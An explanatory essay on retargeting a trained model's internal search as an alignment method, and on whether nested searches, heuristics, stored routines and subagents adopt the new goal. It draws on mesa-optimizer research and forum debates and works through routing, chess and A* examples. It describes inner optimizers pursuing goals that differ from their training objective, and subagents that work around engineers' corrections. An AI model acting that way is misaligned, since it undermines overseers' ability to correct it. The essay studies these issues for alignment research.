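# Nested optimizers and subagents inside a model whose main search is retargeted

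## What it means to retarget a model's search, and what may be nested inside it

Retargeting the search is a proposal for aligning an AI system, which means getting the system to pursue what its developers intend. Engineers would change the goal of a search process inside a trained model by editing the model's internals rather than training it again. The model is a neural network, which developers train by adjusting its numerical weights until it performs well, without specifying what kind of computation it should carry out. The trained network may search, meaning that it goes through possible plans and returns the ones that score well against a goal represented in its internals. If it does, engineers who could read those internals might find the goal and replace it with a better one.

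A capable network would probably contain more than one search, because hard planning problems break into smaller ones. An efficient planner also uses rules of thumb and solutions stored during training, and some researchers expect networks to contain parts with goals of their own. When the main goal changes, these smaller parts may adopt the new one, keep serving the old one, or do something else. If they don't change to match, the model could act partly on wrong goals even though its main search has the right one.

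### Optimizers that training produces

Most of the vocabulary comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. This definition classifies a system by the algorithm it runs, not by its effects. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does no searching; its designer did. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, is an optimizer because it searches through settings of the weights for those that do well on the training objective.

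"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the toy example of an agent trained to find its way through mazes. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. Suppose the trained network plans paths to reach something red. Gradient descent is then the base optimizer, and "reach a door" is the base objective. The network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself runs an optimization process, and "reach something red" is its mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because the mesa-optimizer is one layer below the base optimizer rather than above it.) Training doesn't distinguish the two objectives, because every path to a door is also a path to something red. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the network heads for the red objects as competently as it headed for doors in training.

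Hubinger and colleagues define the inner alignment problem as the task of closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. Outer alignment is the separate task of making the base objective match what the programmers want. Suppose the programmers wanted the agent to leave the building but rewarded it for reaching doors, half of which opened onto cupboards. That would be an outer alignment mistake, and a network that faithfully sought doors would be pursuing the wrong goal.

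Once training ends, the network's actions depend on what it computes, no longer on the base objective. Further training can change that computation, but only indirectly, by rewarding different behaviour in the hope that the goal behind it changes too. This can go wrong, as it did in the maze, where rewarding the network for reaching doors produced one that seeks red things.

### Wentworth's proposal

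The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a more direct remedy in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Someone had pointed out to him that people with elaborate alignment schemes tended to add that everything would work better with better tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Wentworth argued that with good enough tools one could skip the schemes and "just retarget the search".

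The plan needs two assumptions. The first is some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *The Plan* (2023), a yearly account of his research programme, Wentworth states this hypothesis as the idea that many different minds that train or evolve in the same environment converge on roughly the same internal concepts. If that holds, an AI should end up with an internal concept for something worth aiming at, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, a readiness to accept correction). The second assumption is that the argument of Hubinger and colleagues is correct and training produces a general-purpose search, a process that takes in any goal from a wide class and returns a plan that scores well on it. The search has to be general-purpose because a planner that could plan for only one goal could not be given a different one.

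Given both, retargeting takes three steps, which the maze agent can illustrate. The engineers first look inside the network for its concept of a door, then for the process that plans paths. Finally, they rewire that process, or set its input, so that it plans for "door" instead of "red". The network keeps everything it learned about walls, corridors and dead ends, and with luck it now walks to the blue door.

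Wentworth claimed that the method "completely and totally eliminates the inner alignment problem", because engineers set the objective themselves instead of hoping that training has instilled the right one. He did not claim that this solves alignment. Someone still has to choose the target, and he did not think the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He thought engineers would probably have to compose the target from the network's own concepts rather than find it there ready-made. They might also have to repeat the edit throughout training, while the search is only half-formed, so that a misaligned system does not appear before they intervene. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in the network's concepts than "human values".

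Either assumption could be false. Wentworth anticipated this, arguing that the failure of one would probably damage the rival schemes too, and that a system without general-purpose search might not be very dangerous anyway. This is a fair defence of the method as a baseline, but it gives no reason to think that the assumptions hold, and the point about danger holds only if dangerous intelligence requires such a search. In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, called the assumption about search "a very specific claim about how intelligence works" and thought it probably false of the systems that will matter. He added that other schemes can make some use of crude interpretability tools. In a debate between two AIs, for instance, one could point out that its opponent is thinking about pathogens, even if neither could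 say much more about the other's internals. Tools that weak are no help for retargeting. Wentworth agreed that their disagreement depended on these points.

These questions have stayed open. *The Plan* (2023) still treats general-purpose search as something that may or may not turn up across trained systems. It also considers making the edit with a technique that other researchers had used to rewrite facts inside a language model, but concludes that such techniques are not robust, because the components they edit turn out to represent several unrelated things at once. In *The Plan* (2025), retargeting remains the last step of the programme, and nearly all the work goes into understanding abstraction, which has to come first. One commenter there objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the architecture of the human mind, in which case an AI would have no natural counterpart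 for an engineer to point at. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes an attempt, inspired by Wentworth's post, to retarget a small agent trained by reinforcement learning (learning from reward). The experimenter could not locate and retarget any goal-directed reasoning, and found instead reflexes tied to particular goals, which were only partly retargetable. A preliminary failure in a toy agent is weak evidence about large models, but it illustrates how a network can behave purposefully without having an obvious goal to edit.

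The problem of nested parts arises even if the model has the concept, researchers locate the search and the edit succeeds.

### The whole network and the parts inside it

Wentworth's claim relies on a definition of "mesa-optimizer" that fits it less well than it first appears to. Hubinger and colleagues use the term for the entire trained network, and warn that it does not mean a "subsystem" or "some emergent subagent inside that neural network". Retargeting edits one process within the network, so it replaces the mesa-objective only if that process's goal determines how the whole network behaves. If other parts also affect its behavior, the engineers have changed only part of the system whose alignment was in question.

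The choice of name reflects the same concern. The discussion forum LessWrong lists "inner optimizer" and "optimization daemons" as earlier names for the idea. Evan Hubinger has explained that he and his co-authors dropped "inner optimizer" because readers kept taking it to mean several subsystems that emerge within a network and each optimize for something, when the point was to think of the whole learned algorithm as a single optimizer. They disliked "daemon" because it came out of discussions about humans and evolution and had anthropomorphic associations.

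The warning is about what a word means, and a network might still contain several optimizers. Hubinger and his co-authors set that possibility aside as a misreading, but it is the one that matters for retargeting. A nested optimizer is an optimization process inside, or created by, a model that is already an optimizer. If its objective differs from that of the optimizer above it, a gap much like the inner alignment gap appears again one level down.

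### An inner call, a heuristic, a stored routine and a subagent

Not everything below the main search is an optimizer, and the differences affect what changing that search's goal can be expected to do. Suppose a network plans a delivery van's route from Leeds to Bristol, and training has given it the goal of arriving as early as possible. That is its top-level target, the goal of the search that governs the model's behaviour as a whole. Engineers then edit the network so that its top-level target is to burn as little fuel as possible. Vans burn more fuel at full motorway speed than at a steady moderate speed, so the two targets will often favour different roads.

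To plan the trip, the search may start another run of itself, an inner call, on a smaller problem such as getting from Leeds to Birmingham. The inner call receives a goal, works out an answer from scratch, returns it and ends. Wentworth calls the run that no other run has started the outermost call, and retargeting replaces the goal of that call.

A heuristic is a rule or estimate that determines where a search looks first. The network might examine motorways before other roads, or rank junctions by their straight-line distance from Bristol. Both rules only change the order in which the search considers routes, but that order can determine which route it chooses when it has time to consider only a few. Prioritising motorways suits the target the search had before the edit, travel time, because motorways are fast, whereas straight-line distance is a rough guide to both time and fuel.

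The network may not search at all for the stretch around Birmingham, because that stretch came up so often in training that the network now produces the same list of junctions whenever a route comes near the city. This list is a stored routine, meaning a solution or skill that training has fixed in the weights and the network reuses without a new search. It differs from a heuristic, which steers a search rather than replacing it. The list was a good way to get past Birmingham quickly, but that goal is no longer represented anywhere in the computation, so an engineer can't overwrite it there.

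Suppose that some part of the network keeps routes off toll roads. If it does this by subtracting a fixed number from the score of every toll road, we can simply call it a rule. It becomes worth calling a subagent, meaning a part usefully described as having goals and acting on them, when it reaches the same end by different means. For example, it might lower the scores of toll roads where it can influence the scores, and keep toll roads from being considered where it cannot. *What are the differences between subagents and mesa-optimizers?*, an undated explanatory page, adds that subagents combine into a larger agent, whereas a mesa-optimizer is a separate trained model that the base optimizer shapes but does not contain.

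In a real network, these categories would overlap. An inner call can use heuristics, a subagent can run searches, and a sufficiently elaborate stored routine may be hard to distinguish from a search by its outputs. As with the bottle cap, the category depends on the internal algorithm, which current tools often cannot identify.

### A test for propagation

Propagation is the spread of a changed top-level target to the inner parts, so that they select what serves the new target. We can test for it by checking whether, after the edit, a given part selects what serves the new target, the old one, or something else.

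V_old(*x*) is the score that the complete plan would get under the old target if the part produced output *x*, such as a particular route round Birmingham. V_new(*x*) is the plan's score under the new target. The experimenter looks for situations in which different outputs maximize V_old and V_new, runs the edited model there, and records which of the two the part produces. If the fastest route round the city is also the most economical, the part's output doesn't show whether it is following the old target or the new one.

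The experimenter also needs the unedited model for comparison, because the edited model alone doesn't show which parts the edit changed. A part that favours the economical road after the edit may have favoured it before, perhaps because it was always a little inaccurate about speed, and in that case it has not taken on anything new. Similarly, the straight-line estimate serves the new target tolerably well without having changed, so nothing had to propagate to it. A part that serves neither target after the edit may have done so all along, like the part that avoids tolls, or the edit may have broken it by feeding it inputs unlike any it received in training.

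The test also has to examine what the inner part itself produces, because the van's route doesn't show whether that part has changed. The van may take the economical road because the main search overrode the inner part's recommendation, which was still the motorway. In another situation, with less time to plan, that recommendation might determine the route. Examining the part's output takes some of the same interpretability that retargeting needs. If the edit leaves a stored routine's weights alone, the routine cannot change at the moment of the edit, but it might change over weeks of further training. That would be a different achievement, since the attraction of retargeting was that it did not rely on training to move the goal.

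### Wasted effort, distortion and opposition

A part that fails the test is not necessarily harmful. If the network still examines motorways first but has time to examine everything else, it finds the economical route a little later than it might have. The old heuristic wastes some computation but does not change the result.

If the network has time to consider only twenty candidate routes, and all twenty use the motorway, it returns the most economical motorway route and misses a better one on smaller roads. The old target has distorted the result, even though no part of the network is working against the new one. More planning time would fix this distortion, but not the one caused by the stored way round Birmingham, if the network inserts that list of junctions into every plan without examining it.

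Opposition requires more, namely a part that adjusts its behavior to bring about an end that conflicts with the new target. Suppose that the most economical route includes a toll road, and that the engineers notice that the network gives that road a low score and correct the score by hand. If the low score came from a fixed penalty, the correction would remove it. A subagent that avoids tolls might still prevent the road from being chosen, for instance by keeping it out of the list of candidates. Interference that changes in response to attempts to remove it is therefore a sign of opposition. The part doesn't need awareness or ill will, but its outputs must depend on what would bring about its own goal.

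Opposition is not always the worst of the three. A badly placed stored routine in a system that controls something dangerous could do more damage than a weak subagent that the main search usually outweighs. But engineers cannot count on a repair to hold against opposition. They can often tolerate wasted effort, and they can find and fix distortions one at a time and expect each repair to last.

There are four competing views about what would happen if someone changed the target of a model's top-level search. The first is that inner searches take their goals from the search that calls them, so the new target would pass down to them automatically. The second is that training shaped heuristics and stored solutions around the old goal, and they will keep serving it after the edit. The third is that a nested optimizer can have goals of its own, which changing the goal above it does not replace.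 The fourth is that there need not be a top-level target to change, because a mind's behavior may come from the combined influence of a coalition of subagents, with no single goal above them.

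## The view that inner searches take their goals from the search that calls them

Wentworth holds the most optimistic of the four views. He expects a capable model to use the same search procedure for the main problem and its subproblems, so engineers who changed the top-level goal would not need to find the goals of the inner searches.

He set this out in an exchange with Rohin Shah in the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Shah imagined two designs. In one, the whole AI is a single search for a single goal. Engineers would have an obvious goal to replace, but Shah saw no reason for training to keep the search general when it could add shortcuts that serve that one goal. In the other, the search is a tool inside a larger system, and another part of the system decides from moment to moment what to search for. Shah didn't see how retargeting would work there. Engineers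 could remove the part that sets the goals and wire the search to a fixed concept such as "human values". But if that left the AI as capable as before, Shah asked, why hadn't training already done the same with the concept of reward?

Wentworth answered that the engineers should retarget only the outermost call. A search that breaks problems into subproblems has to keep starting new runs of itself with new goals, and the edit would not affect that ability. Shah agreed that training could plausibly produce this architecture and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, though he still expected search to play only a minor role in real systems.

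### From Los Angeles to Seattle

Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, argued that people rarely plan by listing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. Some of the early scepticism had assumed that search works this way, which would make it hopelessly slow on a large problem. People instead solve a few smaller problems in a sensible order, without comparing complete plans. For example, someone fitting a trip to the grocery store into a busy week notices that free time is scarce and shops are plentiful, so they look for a gap in the calendar first and then choose a shop near wherever they will be. Then they remember that they have to take frozen food straight home, so they move the trip to the end of the day.

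His other example is a program that plans a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle. We can write its search procedure as route(start, end). The outermost call, route(Los Angeles, Seattle), picks places the drive might pass through, such as Sacramento and Portland, and starts an inner call for each stretch: route(Los Angeles, Sacramento), route(Sacramento, Portland) and route(Portland, Seattle). Each inner call returns a stretch of road. The outermost call joins the stretches, compares the total with that of a route through San Francisco, and returns the best result. All the calls run the same procedure on different inputs, and the call from Sacramento to Portland works without any information about Seattle.

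If the destination changes to Portland, the outermost call still needs a way to Sacramento and a way from there to Portland, so it starts those two inner calls again, but it never starts the call from Portland to Seattle. If the destination changes to Phoenix, it starts none of the three and instead starts others that lead east. Nobody has to find and delete the old inner calls, since they existed only because the outermost call needed them. In the Portland case, the two inner calls return the same roads as before, but the search started them again because they serve the new goal.

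Some of the guidance inside the search adjusts in the same way. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, decides which place to explore next by calculating, for each place *n*,

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g*(*n*) is the length of the best route found so far from the start to *n*, and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the distance still to go, often the straight-line distance. Each call measures *h* to the destination it has received, so a new destination brings new estimates with it. A heuristic that training had fitted to Seattle alone would not adjust like this.

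This example suits the view better than some others would, because it changes only the destination. In the case of the delivery van, the engineers kept the destination and changed what counted as a good route, from least time to least fuel. The procedure route(start, end) has no input for what counts as a good route. If "shortest time" is built into the procedure and the engineers change only how the outermost call scores finished routes, the inner calls will still choose fast roads. Suppose the fastest road from Sacramento to Portland takes 60 litres of fuel and a slower one takes 50. The inner call returns only the fast road, so the outermost call never considers the slower one. It finds the combination that uses the least fuel, but only among stretches chosen for speed. The result is distorted even without any stored routine or rival goal.

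The new target passes down in full only if the inner calls take a third input, as in route(start, end, cost), and the caller sets that input from its own goal. Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search covers this in theory. But a trained network could have a search that accepts different destinations but always uses the same cost, particularly if destinations varied widely in training while the cost stayed fixed.

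### Why training might favour one reusable search

Wentworth gives several reasons to expect a search that takes its goal as an input. One is that a capable system has to handle many different problems. He lists the jobs of an acquaintance, Benito, who within a couple of years had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad in time for Christmas, moderate online debates and build a prototype of an office. Benito did most of these things only once, so he can't have relied on a separate set of learned responses for each. Thane Ruthenis added in the comments that agents in the real world often meet situations unlike any they have met before, and that if failure there is fatal, selection will push directly towards generality. Wentworth agreed that he had left this out.

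The next reason, compactness, builds on an argument from Hubinger and colleagues that a network that searches for good actions can be much simpler than one that stores the right action for every situation, because it needs only the search procedure and the goal. Wentworth argues that training would favor the simpler network because a policy that pins fewer weights to particular values leaves the rest free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it. Suppose that each pinned weight has to lie within one particular tenth of its range. A policy that pins 100 weights then occupies one part in 10^100 of all possible settings. A policy that pins 98 occupies a hundred times as much, so training is more likely to find it.

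The last reason is recursion, the ability of a procedure to call itself. Solving subproblems is useful on almost any hard task. A search built for a single goal could not be used on them, so the network would need more machinery for each kind of subproblem. A search that takes its goal as an input can handle the main problem and all the subproblems with the same weights. Of the three reasons, this one gives the strongest support to the claim about inner calls. Variety and compactness favour general methods of some sort, while recursion favours a search that accepts goals from another run of itself, which is how a new target would reach the inner searches.

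Ivan Vendrov had argued the opposite in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. He thinks the compactness argument is much weaker for a network with a fixed amount of computation per answer. Search uses computation and memory that the network could use for a better policy without search, and gradient descent does not favor short descriptions strongly enough to make up for this.

He argued this further in the comments under Wentworth's post. As he understood the standard explanation, networks generalize because training penalizes large weights, and a network with small weights isn't the same as one with a short description. He also thought that if most of a trained network's weights were free, engineers should be able to compress a model such as GPT-3 to between a tenth and a hundredth of its size. In practice, he wrote, they could compress models to about half their size before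 performance fell sharply.

Lucius Bushnaq replied to both objections, arguing that having half of the directions free is already a lot, and that a free direction may combine many weights, in which case no single weight can be deleted. He also summarised calculations suggesting that the breadth of a solution (how far the weights can move before performance suffers) depends on how many independent features the network computes and how large they are. That looks like a measure of complexity, though he wasn't sure it was the right one. Vendrov said that a rough equivalence between small weights and short descriptions would be a crux for him.

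The exchange did not prove the compactness argument, because nobody in it had measured whether a search with a goal takes up less of a network than a large collection of rules that performs equally well on realistic tasks. But Wentworth had pointed out that a search can generate its own heuristics, for example by ignoring some of a problem's constraints and solving the easier version. Vendrov found this a strong argument, and the post as a whole moved him substantially towards expecting inner algorithms like A*, despite the compute they need.

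### Recursion in models that reason in text

Vendrov agreed with Wentworth about recursion but restricted the argument to recurrent networks, which repeatedly apply the same weights to their own earlier output. Most large language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. If layer 10 contains a procedure for finding routes, layer 30 cannot call it. The network would need a second copy of the procedure in the later weights, and a third copy for a subproblem of the subproblem. These copies remove most of the saving in weights that was supposed to make a reusable search attractive. Vendrov added in 2022 that recurrent designs might well come back.

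Language models can, in a sense, already make inner calls like this without a change of architecture. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 often write pages of working before they answer. A transformer runs its whole stack of layers once to produce each small piece of text, then runs the same layers again on everything written so far. The text can therefore carry what layer 30 works out back to layer 10 on the next pass. A model planning a long trip might write that it should first find a way to Sacramento, work on that for a page, and then return to the full trip with the answer. The written subgoal serves as the input to an inner call, and the model uses the same weights for both problems.

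Writing at length also weakens Vendrov's assumption that the amount of computation is fixed, because the model can do more computation on a hard problem by writing more. His objection is therefore much weaker against search across many passes, but it stands for search within a single pass, where the layers run once and in order. The loop also shows only that a model could easily reuse one search, not that it does. A model could instead write out patterns of reasoning that it learned separately for each type of problem, and those might not accept an unfamiliar goal.

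If subgoals pass from one call to the next as text, retargeting is harder, because part of what determines the model's behaviour lies outside the internals that engineers would edit. They could replace the goal of the outermost call and still leave in place several pages of text that the model wrote while pursuing the old goal.

### What a subgoal leaves alone

An inner search could receive the right subgoal and still do damage in reaching it. In January 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell argued that this is less likely than it sounds, because instrumental goals (wanted as a means to something else) differ in kind from terminal goals (wanted for their own sake).

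They begin with someone whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. The baker doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, or if the leftover eggs end up on the floor. But the cupboard has no cocoa powder, so the baker has to go out for some, and this errand is a different sort of goal. A baker who melts the oven or breaks the eggs in the rush to the shop has made the cake harder to bake. Unlike the goal of baking the cake, the errand therefore comes with unstated conditions about keeping the oven, eggs and milk usable.

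The same idea applies to a restaurant with several chefs. Each chef cares only about the restaurant's long-term success, and baking a cake is now one task among many. The chef doesn't know what the next customers will order, so has reason not to waste ingredients that other dishes might need. Because other chefs are working too, it also helps to put the eggs back where they will look for them, or to tell them where the eggs are. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for nearly every task, so the chef will keep them available instead of grabbing them. Wentworth and Lorell point out that this behaviour resembles corrigibility, and that nothing extra is needed to produce it, since it follows from treating the cake as a means.

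An earlier discussion, *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, approaches the same distinction through how people plan. People tend to make partial plans and leave subproblems to solve later. Each solution has to fit the rest of the plan. For example, someone who sets out to buy yoghurt also implicitly intends not to spend their life savings on it or die on the way. An outermost objective has no such conditions because it isn't part of a larger plan.

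After a commenter misread the argument, Wentworth restated it in terms of optimization problems. The terminal goal is to choose a whole plan *p* that maximizes *U*(*p*). Each instrumental goal is a subproblem, which is to choose one part of the plan, *x*, that maximizes a narrower score *s*(*x*). To prevent *x* from interfering with the rest of the plan, the subproblem adds the constraint that *x* can't use more than its share of what the other parts need. When someone asked elsewhere how to make the idea precise, one of the proponents suggested starting from the standard mathematical methods for splitting a large optimization problem into smaller ones.

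Those methods often replace a fixed share with a price, and a reader of the 2025 argument suggested thinking of the constraints as a market inside one mind. Each subproblem then maximizes *s*(*x*) − *λr*(*x*), where *r*(*x*) is the amount of the shared resource that *x* uses and *λ* is its price. Suppose that a cake with five eggs scores 4 points more than a cake with three, and that each egg is worth 3 points to the other dishes. Using two extra eggs would take 6 points from the other dishes and add only 4 to the cake, so the chef uses three. The lone baker has no other use for the eggs, so he uses five. Wentworth was comfortable with this version, and said that he had used hard constraints mainly to illustrate the underlying idea. The theorems behind it need assumptions, such as that the value of a good to one user doesn't depend on who else has it.

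When the top-level target changes, an inner call needs its constraints or prices from the caller again, even if its subgoal stays the same. Suppose the restaurant's new aim is to win a cake competition, and an egg is now worth only 1 point to the other dishes. Two extra eggs take 2 points from the other dishes and add 4 to the cake, so the chef should use five. The chef's task is still to bake a good cake, but a chef who works with the old price will use three eggs, and the cake will be worse than the new aim calls for.

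### Whose goals a subgoal respects

Wentworth and Lorell took the argument further than retargeting requires. They reasoned that if the same few resources matter for most goals throughout the world, then a system that avoided interfering with those resources would rarely get in anyone's way, whatever its own goals were. They also suggested building an AI with no terminal goal, whose highest goals were instrumental. Most of the criticism was about this extension.

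One commenter pointed out that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. Any two agents who know they share a goal have reason to keep each other informed, whether or not their tasks are instrumental. The argument gives much less reason to expect cooperation towards outsiders. Wentworth and Lorell had conceded that the chef might be perfectly happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. Another commenter remarked that a chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Others raised war and law enforcement, where the system would need to leave alone the plans of people who are trying to defeat it.

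The commenter who had raised the shared end also predicted that an AI devoted only to widely useful resources would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Wentworth replied that the commenter was treating subgoals as subagents. The commenter had pictured workers who each push a task as far as they can, whereas Wentworth meant the tasks themselves, whose definition already includes leaving room for the others. An AI might build batteries on a large scale, but only in ways that did not obstruct other plans and left the batteries easy for others to use. The commenter accepted the correction and found it illuminating. The correction clarifies Wentworth and Lorell's claim but also narrows it. If deference is part of the definition of a subgoal, then whether some component of a trained network pursues a subgoal in that sense, or something cruder, depends on the network and can't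 be settled by definition.

Retargeting needs only the modest claim that the searches inside one model defer to the goal they serve, and the critics largely granted it. The same commenter wrote that a system pursuing a terminal goal must be able to stop and modify the processes that work for it, which creates a natural pressure for those processes to allow this. Another reader objected even to the modest claim, using the example of a head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation. The closure makes every other chef's task impossible for weeks but eventually leaves the restaurant better off, and a constraint against making other subgoals harder would have ruled it out.

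This seems right as an objection to the restaurant argument. It is less damaging to the view about inner calls, because chefs who care only about the restaurant have no reason to resist the closure. It shows that the constraints have to give way when the goal above them requires it. One way to achieve this is to check each action against the terminal goal itself. The commenter who had predicted the batteries called this forward-checking and expected it to be common in simple situations. After a change of target, a model that forward-checks uses the new goal, while a model that follows constraints worked out earlier keeps meeting the old goal's requirements until something recalculates them. Forward-checking takes far more computation when many subproblems run at once, because the model has to evaluate their actions in combination. There is therefore more reason for larger systems to rely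 on constraints, and they have more constraints that could go out of date.

### An inner call that is already running

On this view, an inner call receives its goal when it starts, but that goal doesn't necessarily change if the caller's goal changes during the call. Suppose engineers change the destination from Seattle to Phoenix while an inner call is working on the road from Portland to Seattle. Unless something stops that call, it finishes and returns a good road that the outermost call no longer needs, which wastes a little effort. If the engineers instead change the criterion from time to fuel, the returned road still fits into the plan, and the outermost call may accept it even though the inner call chose it for speed. That would distort the result until the search planned that stretch again.

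Inner searches that act in the world can leave more behind when the main search is retargeted. For example, a chef sent out for cocoa just before the restaurant drops desserts may come back with a bag that nobody needs. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, the chef won't have emptied the till or wrecked the kitchen to get it, so the restaurant can still use both for the new menu. Their argument gives the most protection when the old and new targets need the same things.

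On this view, an inner call also has no reason to resist the change, since cocoa was only worth having for the cake. But this affects what the call does only if it represents what the cocoa was for. A search that holds only the instruction to get cocoa will plan around a closed shop, and it may treat a cancelled order the same way, because both prevent it from getting cocoa. Leaving out the purpose matters more the longer an inner call runs and the more obstacles it can handle.

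Engineers could avoid most of these problems by stopping every running call before the edit, clearing the model's accumulated plans and notes, and starting the edited outermost call from scratch. A model between tasks would lose almost nothing, but an agent in the middle of a week's work would lose its progress. Any actions the agent had already started in the world would also continue.

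## The view that heuristics and stored solutions keep serving the old goal

Rohin Shah's main objection to retargeting was that the goal of a search may have little influence on what the search finds. A model that can perform 10^15 arithmetic operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and return the best, but then the result depends mostly on which plans it considered. Replacing the goal changes how the model chooses between plans, but the plans may still come from heuristics that training shaped around the old goal. Shah expected models to rely heavily on such heuristics, which need much less computation than search, because developers select strongly for efficiency.

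A simple calculation shows how much the proposals can matter. If the proposed plans' scores under the new target are normally distributed, the best of ten plans scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred about 2.5, and the best of a million about 4.9. If proposals shaped by the old goal average five standard deviations below those from a generator fitted to the new goal, picking the best of a million only brings the model up to about the fitted generator's average plan. A commenter who agreed with Shah that the result depends mostly on the proposals still thought the gain from selection was worth having, because a model can get it for any goal if it judges plans better than chance.

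### A chess engine with a new goal

Another commenter in the same thread illustrated the objection with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Stockfish's search through possible moves could serve other goals, but it is fast because it uses specialised heuristics to identify moves that are likely to win. The commenter imagined retargeting Stockfish to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has. Taken literally, this goal is trivial, because players start with eight pawns and can never gain one, but the objection also applies to harder goals, such as keeping as many pawns as possible until move 60.

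If a chess engine were retargeted to keep its pawns, the rules of chess and the look-ahead would carry over, but its judgements of positions might not. The chess programmer H. G. Muller (2018), for instance, calls a bishop and pawn against a knight "pretty hopeless", because the defender can give up the knight for the pawn and reach a certain draw. An engine might store this judgement as a low score. The danger to the pawn also matters when the goal is to keep pawns, but the score records only the low chance of winning.

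Endgame tables are a more extreme case. They store results for positions with few pieces left, so the engine can look up the answer instead of searching. Muller explains that programmers build them by working backwards from all possible checkmates, so every entry depends on the goal of giving checkmate. Programmers also have to choose what to count, such as the number of moves to mate, and Chess Programming Wiki's *Endgame Tablebases* lists this metric among the things that determine a table's size. For the pawn goal, they could use the same method but would have to recompute the tables from different final positions. Muller notes that an engine could do such an analysis during play with four or five pieces on the board. The work grows quickly with more pieces.

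The commenter doubted that equally good heuristics for the pawn goal exist. Assuming they do requires something like the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly the idea that an agent with one goal can copy whatever strategies work for an agent with another. Finding such heuristics would probably take a whole parallel learning process.

### What depends on the environment and what depends on the goal

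Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be treating search as guessing and checking, separate from heuristics. A* uses heuristics and is still a search. Shah knew this, but thought A* made the problem worse because engineers would have to replace both the goal and the heuristic. Even a perfect description of the right goal wouldn't tell them what the new heuristic should be. He added that heuristics in a system more powerful than today's would presumably have to be even more specialised.

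Wentworth's answer was relaxation, in which a search generates its own heuristics by ignoring some constraints. If the search ignores a maze's walls, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, and its length is a useful estimate of the distance in the real maze. When the goal changes, the same procedure produces a new heuristic without anyone having to write it by hand.

He also argued that heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance is a useful heuristic for planning a drive between almost any two towns. If free time is scarce, looking for a gap in the calendar first is a good way to plan a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema. Wentworth's reason was that most problems in an environment share constraints, such as physical laws, human laws and limited money, and that the same few constraints tend to be the tightest for many different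 goals. He reasoned similarly that if a subproblem comes up under many goals, a stored answer to it speeds up the search for all of them. He did not count stored answers as heuristics, because they mostly don't steer the search.

These arguments are strongest for heuristics that take the goal as an input, as straight-line distance does. A network trained to reach only one place could save computation by storing finished estimates for that place instead. Relaxation can replace those estimates after the goal changes, but only if the network has a procedure for it and time to run it. Shah's view therefore fits a model trained on one fixed goal, and Wentworth's fits a model that had to plan for many.

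The claim that stored solutions only speed up a search is true as long as each one matches what a fresh search would return. The delivery van's stored junctions round Birmingham may no longer match once the goal is to save fuel.

Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether engineers with full access to an adult's brain could easily retarget the person's search. Shah expected that they couldn't, while Wentworth thought they basically could, since people take on unfamiliar jobs all the time. But Wentworth conceded that most people mostly act on stored answers and seldom use their general search, so someone whose search had a single fixed target would be very unlike a normal human. Editing the search would leave those stored answers in place, and habits in people and animals can outlast the goals they once served.

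### A* with an out-of-date heuristic

A small map shows how an old heuristic affects a search for a new goal. The start is S, the old goal is O and the new goal is N. Two other places, A and B, lie between them. All the roads run both ways, with these lengths: S–A 1, A–O 1, A–N 5, S–B 2 and B–N 2. The shortest route from S to N is S–B–N, at 4. The alternative, S–A–N, is 6.

| Place | Stored estimate (distance to O) | Correct estimate (distance to N) |
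|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 4 |
| A | 1 | 5 |
| O | 0 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| N | 6 | 0 |

A* keeps a list of the places it has reached but not yet expanded. Expanding a place means following each road out of it and recording any shorter way of reaching its neighbours. At each step, A* picks the place with the lowest *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the distance from the start and *h* is the estimated distance remaining to the goal. It stops when it picks the goal.

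Suppose engineers change the goal to N but leave the stored estimates alone. A* expands S and reaches A, with *f* = 1 + 1 = 2, and B, with *f* = 2 + 4 = 6. It expands A next and reaches the old goal, O, with *f* = 2 + 0 = 2, and N, with *f* = 6 + 6 = 12. It then expands O, which leads nowhere new, before expanding B and finding a shorter way to N, which lowers *f* for N to 4 + 6 = 10. It picks N and returns the best route, S–B–N, after expanding S, A, O and B. With the correct estimates, it would have expanded only S and B before picking N.

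A greedy search ignores *g* and always picks the place with the lowest *h*. With the stored estimates, it goes from S to A, finds N from there, and returns S–A–N, which is 50% longer than the best route. A* returns the same route if it has to stop after three expansions, because it has expanded S, A and O, and the only route it has found to N goes through A. A search with no heuristic would rate B and O equally after expanding A, since both are 2 from the start, and might expand B in time. The old heuristic always ranks O ahead of B, so under a tight limit it can be worse than having none.

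### Why a finished search still finds the best route

A* found the best route with the old estimates because they were consistent. An estimate *h* is consistent if, for every road from *x* to *y* with length *c*(*x*, *y*),

*h*(*x*) ≤ *c*(*x*, *y*) + *h*(*y*).

Distances to O always meet this condition, because the shortest route from *x* to O can't be longer than the road to *y* followed by the shortest route from *y* to O. This is true whatever the search's current destination is.

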